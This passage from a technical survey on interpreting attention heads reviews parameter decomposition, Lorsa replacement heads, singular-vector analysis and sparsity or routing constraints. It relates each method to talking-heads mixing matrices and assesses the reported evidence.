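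The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents and needed 205 for an average token. In the attention part of the second layer (numbered 1), they found 15 subcomponents for queries, 48 for keys, 226 for values and 97 for outputs. Every query and key subcomponent had weight in more than one head.

They consider this only weak evidence of shared computation. The sizes of the pieces, like the entries of P_l, also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The products u_c^h · u′_d^h don't, so they are better evidence.

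### One attention rule in several heads

The clearest case of sharing is attention to the previous token. Head 1 of layer 1 puts about 60 percent of its attention on that token, and other heads in the layer also attend to it substantially. Query subcomponent 316 is needed on 96.7 percent of tokens, and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8 percent. In several heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones.

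Removing query subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This is good evidence that several heads share one attention rule.

This kind of sharing may let the layer move more information and, as section 7 noted, may not meet the stricter standard for attention superposition. The heads' OV circuits mostly read from different subspaces, which overlap about as much as random ones or less, so several heads can retrieve more about the previous token than one could.

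The same query subcomponent also works with key subcomponent 119, which is needed on 16 percent of tokens, to direct attention to punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to those a few tokens back.

A third, more local behavior helps the model recognize constructions such as "there is". Query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with key subcomponents for "it" and "there". The interaction is strongest in head 3, weaker in head 5 and nearly absent elsewhere. It is imprecise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

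VPD can also separate the rule that directs attention from the information that attention moves. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Layer 3 uses a general previous-token rule to attend to "princess", and a value subcomponent associated with women carries information from that position. Removing one output subcomponent from this layer changed the top prediction to "his".

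Six subcomponents across the model were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895. But that probability fell below 0.0005 when the researchers searched for damaging ways to restore parts of the other subcomponents. A set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 under the same kind of test. The explanation using six subcomponents is easy to follow, but it leaves out whatever normally stops competing predictions.

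### Does the decomposition find the model's own parts?

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
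| Needed ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The sum of all the subcomponents is therefore close to the original weights, but the small set selected for each token misses a good deal. The harder removal test also exposes errors. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83, where zero means identical predictions, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every such search, because a long enough one can exploit small amounts of noise in unused parts. But they expect that better methods could produce decompositions that withstand much more.

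One result suggests that VPD finds real structure in the model. Across four runs, the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which are networks that imitate a layer using a large set of features, used more features when given more.

An earlier version of the method, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), also did well on a toy induction model whose mechanism is known. It used one subcomponent for each query and key matrix, and eleven for the second layer's value matrix.

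But the method also influences how the weights are divided into subcomponents. Suppose six heads read the same query direction and the model needs all six at once. Six separate subcomponents would incur six penalties, while one spanning all six heads would incur only one. The shared direction is present in the weights, but the training objective favors counting it as one unit. Restricting each subcomponent to rank one is another choice, and it doesn't guarantee that each has a single purpose. Some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input was positive or negative along the reading direction.

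It is also unclear how well VPD scales. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four texts that activated a component and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the one that didn't. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. VPD scored 37 percent on GPT-2 small, 20 on Gemma-2-2B and 22 on Qwen-3-8B, while their own method scored 68, 62 and 57. Only the Qwen matrix came from an attention layer. The researchers were also testing VPD against a method they were proposing, so the results don't settle how well a carefully tuned decomposition of a whole large model would work.

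Their method switches each weight component on or off according to a learned feature of the residual stream. In induction head 5.5 of GPT-2 small, it found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. The features make components easier to interpret, but they make the units depend on a second learned decomposition. Cao and colleagues note that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one matches what the model does.

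### Thousands of small replacement heads

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, starts from what an attention layer does instead of its weights. He and colleagues train a much wider layer to produce the same output as the original from the same input. Each Lorsa head reads one direction v from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction o:

z_i = Σ_j a_ij (v · x_j),  head output at i = z_i o

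At each position, the layer keeps only the heads with the largest values of z_i. For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads of each layer, and 64 are active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32, and 128 are active at a time. The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the original layer.

Ideally, each small head would also have a very simple QK circuit. But performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues made queries and keys shorter than in the original heads, so they kept the original length and let groups of heads share a QK circuit. In Pythia-160M, each layer has 96 QK circuits, each shared by 64 Lorsa heads. Each group closely resembles an ordinary head whose 64 value directions can switch on and off separately.

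The interpretability test had GPT-4o write a description of each Lorsa head from examples, then use it to predict the head's behavior on other text. Lorsa scored higher than the sparse autoencoder features described in section 7 in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and about the same in the other 15. Both methods scored worse in deeper layers. So Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as autoencoder features, and they have the advantage of showing an attention pattern for each unit.

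Lorsa recovered several known kinds of heads, including induction heads, heads that continue a number sequence, and heads that attend to the first token. It often found narrower versions of them. One Lorsa head does induction only for "you", and its output comes almost equally from two induction heads in Pythia-160M, 5.0 and 5.7. Other Lorsa heads specialize in last names or abbreviations.

When Llama-3.1-8B is given the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way. This is easier to explain as a set of simple tests than as one head that "copies numbers".

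He and colleagues also traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. For about half, a single original head accounted for at least 90 percent of the contribution. About a quarter needed two original heads, and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text reports a lower figure, with only about 25 percent of units spread over several heads. By either count, many Lorsa heads could reasonably be assigned to a single original head.

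### What the replacement gets wrong

In one comparison, Lorsa left about 11.3 percent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. This rose to 12.4 percent when He and colleagues copied the original QK circuits and froze them. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original circuits don't contain. That could be a problem, because an attention pattern the original layer never computes might help predict the layer's output without being part of how the layer works.

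Several features of the Lorsa heads come from the method. The researchers choose how many heads there are and how many can be active, and they limit each head to one output direction. Groups of heads share QK circuits as a compromise to save parameters, and the heads in some groups have no clear relationship in meaning. Most heads are inactive despite efforts to tune the training. Lorsa recovers known heads, which is evidence that it also finds real structure, but this doesn't show that the original layer has the same boundaries between small heads.

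When Lorsa and sparse autoencoders are trained on the same layers, their errors tend to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens. This may mean that attention outputs contain structure that a small number of active directions can't capture.

Lorsa's developers have since combined it with transcoders, which replace the feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides a tool that uses both to build circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, with Lorsa heads as separate nodes.

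### Anthropic's replacement layer

Anthropic tried a similar replacement layer but did not get it to work well. In a 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe training a layer with many heads to imitate an original attention layer while keeping each head simple. Their preferred penalty for a head was

(‖QK‖ × ‖OV‖)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where the bars stand for the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Suppose two unrelated rules each need one direction of strength 1 in both circuits. As separate heads they cost 1 + 1 = 2. In a single head, both norms are 2, so with β = 0.75 the cost is 4^0.75, or about 2.8. The penalty therefore favors separating them.

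An induction head is different because it has to copy many possible tokens using the same matching rule. If it needs ten directions in each circuit, the penalty for one head is 100^0.75, or about 32. Splitting it into 100 heads, one for each pair of directions, would raise the total penalty to 100. Unlike Lorsa, this design could therefore keep a computation that uses many directions in one unit.

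The replacement layer learned some recognizable heads, including ones for induction and for individual skip-trigrams, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues found it hard to scale the layer efficiently to many heads, and they had many possible penalties and settings to choose from but no clear measure for comparing them. Their best guess was that the training was poorly optimized, and they thought the approach could probably work, though not easily. Lorsa's later results give this view some support, but Lorsa avoids part of the problem by fixing the number of output directions in advance.

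They then tried multitoken transcoders, which reuse the original attention patterns instead of learning new ones. Each feature moves information with its own weighted sum of the original heads' patterns. P_w performs the same operation in talking-heads attention, but here the weights come from the interpretability tool, and the original model has no mixing matrix.

When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Features that can use several heads should in principle never do worse, since they can also use just one. But the size of the gap and the loss of interpretability are moderate evidence that computations are spread across heads.

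Their results also cast doubt on using a fixed size for units. When they grouped features that used similar combinations of heads, group sizes varied smoothly rather than splitting into one-direction and many-direction behaviors. If attention behaviors form a continuum, a rank-one unit is mostly a convenient choice. They also found that one autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two trained separately, so some units may extend across layers.

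Multitoken transcoders can't explain why the original heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues studied this by trying to rebuild each head's attention from pairs of one query direction and one key direction. They struggled to do this accurately with few active pairs, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Like the failed attempts to shorten queries in Lorsa, this suggests that attention rules often need several directions. VPD can describe such rules more flexibly because any query subcomponent can interact with any key subcomponent.

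### Directions within one head

*Beyond Components* keeps the original heads and looks for smaller units inside them. It uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one parts. Each part has a reading direction and a writing direction. The reading directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. For a head in GPT-2 small, this gives 64 parts for the QK circuit and 65 for the OV circuit, including a constant term.

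The researchers then learned a number between 0 and 1 for each part, showing how much of it a particular task needs. They did the same for the feed-forward layers. Training rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalized the total amount kept. They tested the method on three tasks: working out who receives an object, choosing a gendered pronoun, and completing a year with a larger number.

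| Task | Directions kept | Original accuracy | Accuracy after masking | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 8.7% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Larger number | 4.8% | Not given | Not given | 33% |

The pronoun result is good, but much of the behavior on the number task is missing. The selected parts also apply only to the task used to select them, so a part that is unnecessary for the pronoun task may still be important on ordinary text.

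Earlier research identified head 9.6 as a "name mover", which copies the right name to the end of a sentence about giving something to someone. One of its directions mainly distinguishes the first token from all others. Another separates names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went". A third responds strongly to names, sometimes more so at their first mention. In one example, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 when repeated.

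An advantage of these directions over VPD and Lorsa is that finding them doesn't require training a second model. If the singular values all differ, the decomposition is unique apart from signs. But uniqueness doesn't make each direction a natural unit of computation, because the method requires the directions to be perpendicular even if the ones the head uses are not.

Suppose a head does two equally strong jobs that write in perpendicular directions but read from overlapping ones, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first singular component writes an equal mixture of the two jobs and the second writes their difference, so neither isolates a job. *Beyond Components* acknowledges that there is no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful subroutines, and that its method ignores interactions between heads.

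The directions often correspond to something meaningful. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) cites several studies that found that many of the features a head uses lie close to a single singular vector. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) automatically labels the top three singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B and reports understandable descriptions. Other features need more than one direction. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small subspaces and uses them to explain attention scores in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

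### Which units would carry over to mixed heads?

The studies above tested their methods on models without mixing matrices, so what follows is reasoning about talking-heads attention, not an experimental result.

VPD would probably need the least change. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that parameter decomposition can apply to any architecture. With static mixing, the contribution of a query-key pair to softmax head b is still one number times the same two readings of the tokens. That number is now

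Σ_a P_l[a, b] (u_c^a · u′_d^a)

Mixing therefore changes how strongly a pair affects each softmax head, but not what the pair detects. The same argument applies to value and output subcomponents, using P_w. With dynamic mixing, this strength would vary between texts, but researchers could still name the pair and measure the variation. They would need to test whether a small set of subcomponents is enough for each token.

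Lorsa could also be trained on a mixed layer, because it only needs the layer's inputs and outputs. But in ordinary models, its queries and keys had to be at least as long as the original head's. The effective heads from section 5 can have QK circuits of rank 768 instead of 64, so Lorsa might need much longer queries and keys, or have a larger error. Dynamic mixing would be even harder, because Lorsa's own QK circuits are fixed.

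Multitoken transcoders fit static mixing particularly well because their features already use weighted sums of attention patterns. If P_w is square and invertible, the patterns before and after P_w can produce the same set of sums, so the choice between them would not limit what a feature can represent.

One can also compute singular directions for effective heads from the weights alone. But each circuit could have twelve times as many directions as in an ordinary T5 base head, and related directions would appear in several effective heads because those heads combine the same original circuits. Decomposing the value heads' OV circuits would be more manageable because those circuits keep their original rank, but it wouldn't explain where attention goes.

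A direct comparison using VPD seems feasible. Researchers could train two 67-million-parameter models, one with mixing matrices and one without, and decompose both. If mixing makes computation harder to separate, the mixed model should need more subcomponents per token to reach the same error, or its subcomponents should be harder to describe. If mixing only redistributes the same operations over different heads, both measures should be similar in the two models.

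## Can mixing be restricted so that heads stay readable, and at what cost?

The methods in the last section take a trained model as it is. A designer can instead restrict the model during training, so that heads have fewer ways to share work or blend signals. Researchers have restricted which parts of the residual stream a head may use, how many weights are nonzero, and how many tokens a head attends to. None of these projects started from talking-heads attention, so their results are only indirect evidence about its mixing matrices.

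### Cutting the residual stream into blocks

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox split the residual stream into two vectors that add up to the usual one. The token stream starts as the token's input embedding, and only attention updates it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the feed-forward layers update it. The main models have six layers, six heads and vectors of 516 entries, divided into six blocks of 86.

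Queries and keys can draw on every entry of both streams. The restriction applies to the values, which come from the token stream alone, and to the heads' outputs. Kerce and Fox compare three kinds of mixing at these two points:

- **Dense** mixing is the ordinary design, in which a head can read from and write to every block.
- **Independent** mixing gives each block its own 86-by-86 matrix, so head 3 takes its values from block 3 and writes only to block 3.
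- **Kronecker** mixing uses one number for each pair of heads, which multiplies a whole block at once.

Kronecker mixing therefore combines the vectors that heads move, whereas P_l and P_w combine scores and attention weights. Heads are separable in all three versions, including the dense one, for the reason given in section 1. The restriction limits where in the residual stream a head can read and write.

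It also makes the OV circuits very simple. Let R_V and R_O be the 6-by-6 matrices for values and outputs, and let t_m(j) be block m of the normalized token stream at position j. Head h then adds the following to block k at position i:

Σ_m R_O[k, h] R_V[h, m] Σ_j a_h(i, j) t_m(j)

Apart from the normalization, the twelve numbers in row h of R_V and column h of R_O describe everything the head does with the tokens it attends to. In the dense model, this takes 88,752 weights per head.

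However, such a head can't recombine the entries inside a block, so the feed-forward layers would probably have to do most of the conversion from object to category, which head 11 did in the burger example. Heads also can't pass on what a feed-forward layer has computed, because values never come from the context stream. Those results can only influence where the heads attend.

### The cost in prediction

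The table gives the loss on held-out text, along with the increase in perplexity that the rounded losses imply.

| Attention | Feed-forward layers | Loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 6% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 8% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 22% |

Kerce and Fox calculate that full independence raises the loss by 8 percent, comparing the losses directly. Most of that increase comes from restricting the feed-forward layers. Restricting attention raises the loss only a little, considering that Kronecker mixing replaces about 530,000 weights per layer with 72. Over six layers, this removes about 3.2 million weights from a model of roughly 23 million. The paper reports no control that adds those weights back elsewhere, so part of the increase may come from having a smaller model.

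The small differences in loss are not reliable, so the gap of 0.02 between Kronecker and independent attention is no reason to prefer one over the other. Kerce and Fox report no repeated runs, and their results are sometimes inconsistent. A six-head Kronecker model has a loss of 2.48 in one experiment and 2.84 in another, with the same vocabulary size and number of passes through the data. According to the main text, the four losses in the table come from models whose attention updates the token stream, but according to the appendix, they come from models that keep it frozen.

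The models are also tiny, at 23 to 29 million parameters, and Kerce and Fox trained them only on school materials in mathematics, science and reading. They acknowledge that such text probably makes interpretable structure easier to learn, and that restricting mixing may hurt performance more in larger models trained on web text.

### Can one read the routing matrices?

Kerce and Fox plotted R_V and R_O for every layer. In the first two layers the weights are fairly uniform and close to 1. They vary more in deeper layers, and the largest, about 3.5, are in the last layer. The paper calls head 0 a hub, with strong inputs from several sources and outputs to many targets.

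Like the matrices in section 4, these plots show how much is mixed and with what sign, but not the content being mixed. The sources in R_V are also blocks of the token stream, although the paper describes them as heads. Block 2 holds part of the token's embedding plus whatever earlier heads wrote there, and under Kronecker mixing every head can write to every block. Interpreting a large weight on block 2 would require studying what the block contains, which the paper does not do.

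A milder form of the scale problem from section 4 applies here. Doubling row h of R_V and halving column h of R_O changes nothing, so it is better to interpret the products of the two. Head 0 has large weights in both matrices, so it would probably still look like a hub after this correction. The weights' growth with depth is less informative because it may only offset the growth of the residual stream, as Golovneva and colleagues suggested for their model.

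Uniform weights deserve more attention than the hub because if all the weights in a layer were equal, all six heads would move the same sum of blocks, write it to the same places, and differ only in where they attend. Kerce and Fox interpret the early layers as sharing information broadly, but it is equally accurate to say the routing there barely distinguishes one head from another. This uniformity may be left over from initialization, since the paper doesn't give the starting values of the matrices.

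Kerce and Fox also use the routing to explain the results of an experiment in which they multiplied all attention scores in trained models by up to 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. At a factor of 16, the loss rose by 16 percent with Kronecker mixing, 20 percent with dense mixing and 27 percent with independent attention. In their account, when one head picks the wrong token, the heads that receive its output can compensate. But they report no experiment, in the main text or the appendix, that changes a single routing weight or removes the hub, so this is a conjecture. If it is correct, it also makes the heads harder to interpret, because removing one head at a time reveals little about heads that compensate for each other.

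### Do restricted heads specialize?

To look for specialized heads, Kerce and Fox measured how often each head attended most strongly to the word that a pronoun or description refers to. The best head in the model with independent attention did so in 48.3 percent of cases. In the dense model, accuracy was spread across heads at 25 to 30 percent. Queries and keys are unrestricted in both models, so limiting what information heads can move seems to have changed where they attend.

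This is suggestive, but 48.3 percent is the best result among 36 heads in one model, and attending to the right word doesn't prove that the model uses it. The comparison also leaves out the Kronecker model. The paper still states that heads specialized in this task receive strong routing weights from syntactic heads in earlier layers, but it reports no measurement that identifies either group of heads in the Kronecker model.

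In a follow-up, *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) ran the missing kind of experiment on a related design, removing pairs of heads from two dual-stream models that differed only in training. One was trained to predict the next token from the last layer, as usual, and the other from every layer. The table shows the change in the probability of the right answer, in percentage points.

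| Task | Test cases | Trained at the last layer | Trained at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 8 | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 16 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Ambiguous pronouns | 50 | +0.05 | +1.15 |

With ordinary training, removing the heads made little difference, so separating the streams was not enough to make these heads individually important. Removing them had a larger effect when every layer was trained to predict. Kerce describes the effects as 5 to 23 times larger, but the factor of 23 comes from the last row, where removing the heads slightly improved the answers. Results in that row varied so much between cases (a standard deviation of 6.32 points) that the average of 1.15 points over 50 cases could easily be due to chance. The other two rows are more persuasive but are based on only 8 and 16 cases.

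### Penalizing heads that work on the same token

An earlier project aimed directly at the interference described in section 7, where heads' outputs add up or cancel to implement a rule that no single head implements. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, which grew out of a 2023 research program, Chris Mathwin and two colleagues train a new attention layer to reproduce the output of an existing one, with twice as many heads. Each head has a gate for every pair of tokens:

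g_h(i, j) = clamp(α_h(i) β_h(j), 0, 1)

The layer computes α_h(i) and β_h(j) from the residual stream at the two positions and clamps their product to between 0 and 1. The resulting gate, g_h, multiplies the head's attention weight. Training penalizes the 0.6-norm of the gates across heads, (Σ_h g_h^0.6)^(1/0.6). This norm is 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.59 for two half-open gates, so the penalty is lower when only one head handles each pair of tokens.

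In the largest test, a four-head model had learned five conflicting skip-trigrams, four in single heads and one spread over all four. In the gated layer with eight heads, each skip-trigram had its own head, and removing any combination of the other heads didn't change the top prediction. Two smaller models gave the same result.

With eight heads for five rules, the extra heads alone might have helped. Mathwin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly compare their layer with an equally wide one without the penalty. They also list untuned settings, heads that seemed to do nothing, and the possibility that the new layer computes the same output in a different way. They used only toy models whose rules they knew in advance. The penalty applies to heads that attend to the same token, so it may not prevent the kind of sharing in section 7's two-signal task, where the heads usually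 attend to different tokens.

A commenter on the post added two more cases. A penalty within one layer doesn't discourage heads in different layers from sharing a job. And some jobs need two heads because they move more information than one head can carry. Three such jobs could use three heads in overlapping pairs, or six heads in separate pairs. Both arrangements open two gates per job, so the penalty doesn't favor the one that is easier to interpret.

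### Sparse weights

One can also limit the number of connections in the whole model, rather than control which heads work together. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small OpenAI models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each entry of a head's queries, keys and values therefore depends on only a few entries of the residual stream.

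One of these models uses a single attention head to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. A neuron in the first feed-forward layer marks opening quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. The head uses the first signal as a key and the second as a value, so it attends to the opening quote and copies its type. The two neurons, the query-key entry and the value entry have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. The readable unit here is an entry within a head. Gao and colleagues also made the heads small, with 16 entries each. They believe this makes the heads more single-purpose, but they describe the evidence as anecdotal.

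Across 20 simple tasks, the parts of a sparse model needed for a task had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss. Some concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work, especially in harder tasks. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as a dense model of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones.

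A small circuit can also misrepresent what a head does in the full model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories. In one model, a head attended from the end of a sentence to the name "rita" in order to predict "she". Pruning removed all of the head's query and key entries, so it then attended evenly to all tokens. The pruned circuit still gave the right answer because the head's remaining value entries responded almost only to names.

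Pruning even produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95 percent accuracy. The circuit for the real pronoun task had about 10 nodes. The post attributes this to the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Its pruning also set removed parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average, which may give larger but more faithful circuits.

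Evidence that doesn't depend on pruning also favors sparse models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a rule for when a single weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. About 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, and all the weights came from feed-forward layers, so the result may not carry over to attention heads.

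### Sparse attention

Restricting attention patterns takes much less training, because one can start from a trained model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to every pair of tokens in every head. A gate is more likely to open when the head's own score for that pair is higher, and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a chosen target.

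GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections between tokens, or fewer than ten per head in a text of 64 tokens, with a target loss of 3.50 compared with 3.48 originally. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 percent, with a target loss of 2.29 compared with 2.25. These targets correspond to perplexity increases of about 2 and 4 percent, so the abstract's statement that the models retain their original loss is slightly too strong.

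On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 percent of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. This is good evidence that a behavior can be concentrated in fewer heads with little loss of performance, but Draye and colleagues did not measure whether each head does fewer things. A head that attends to one token at a time can still do unrelated things in different texts. Its OV circuit is also as hard to read as before, since the method doesn't constrain what a head writes.

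The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of sparse attention, and unstable training and poor scaling as the main limitations of sparse weights. For anyone who wants to study a large existing model, the need to fine-tune is a much smaller obstacle.

### Values that answer yes-or-no questions

*Legible-by-Construction* constrains the value vectors, which sparse attention leaves unrestricted. It passes every entry of a head's value vector through a sigmoid, so each lies between 0 and 1 and can act as a detector for some property of the token. In an ordinary head, one can rotate the value vectors and undo the rotation in the output matrix, so a single entry has no fixed meaning. The sigmoid removes this freedom. Two training penalties push each entry to be active in few contexts and to stay close to 0 or 1.

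In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62 percent of the value entries became selective detectors, rising to 70 to 95 percent in the deepest layers. Performance on three language tests was about the same as an ordinary model's, though one version had worse perplexity on one of them. Each result comes from a single run. Some entries still respond to several unrelated things, and some combinations of bounded and ordinary heads made training diverge. The output matrix remains unrestricted, so the detectors show what a head reads from a token but not what it then writes. Restricting the output instead, by tying it to the vocabulary, made the values constant and therefore useless.

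### Limiting the mixing matrices themselves

Nobody appears to have trained a talking-heads model that limits how many heads P_l and P_w can combine. A simple penalty on the size of the entries would not work for P_l, because the model could shrink a row and enlarge that head's queries to compensate. Mathwin and colleagues faced a similar problem and normalized the value and output weights so that these weights could not grow to compensate for smaller gates.

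Limiting the number of nonzero entries avoids this problem. If each softmax head in T5 base could draw on only two query-key heads, its scoring rule would have a rank of at most 128 instead of 768, and a researcher would have two QK circuits to explain instead of twelve.

Golovneva and colleagues came closest to this by mixing heads in pairs, and their results (section 3) show that limited mixing can work better than no mixing. But they didn't train a version that mixes all 16 heads, which would have shown how much performance is lost by limiting the mixing. Training the 12-head T5 model with two, three or six inputs per head would show how much of the gain from talking-heads attention requires dense mixing.
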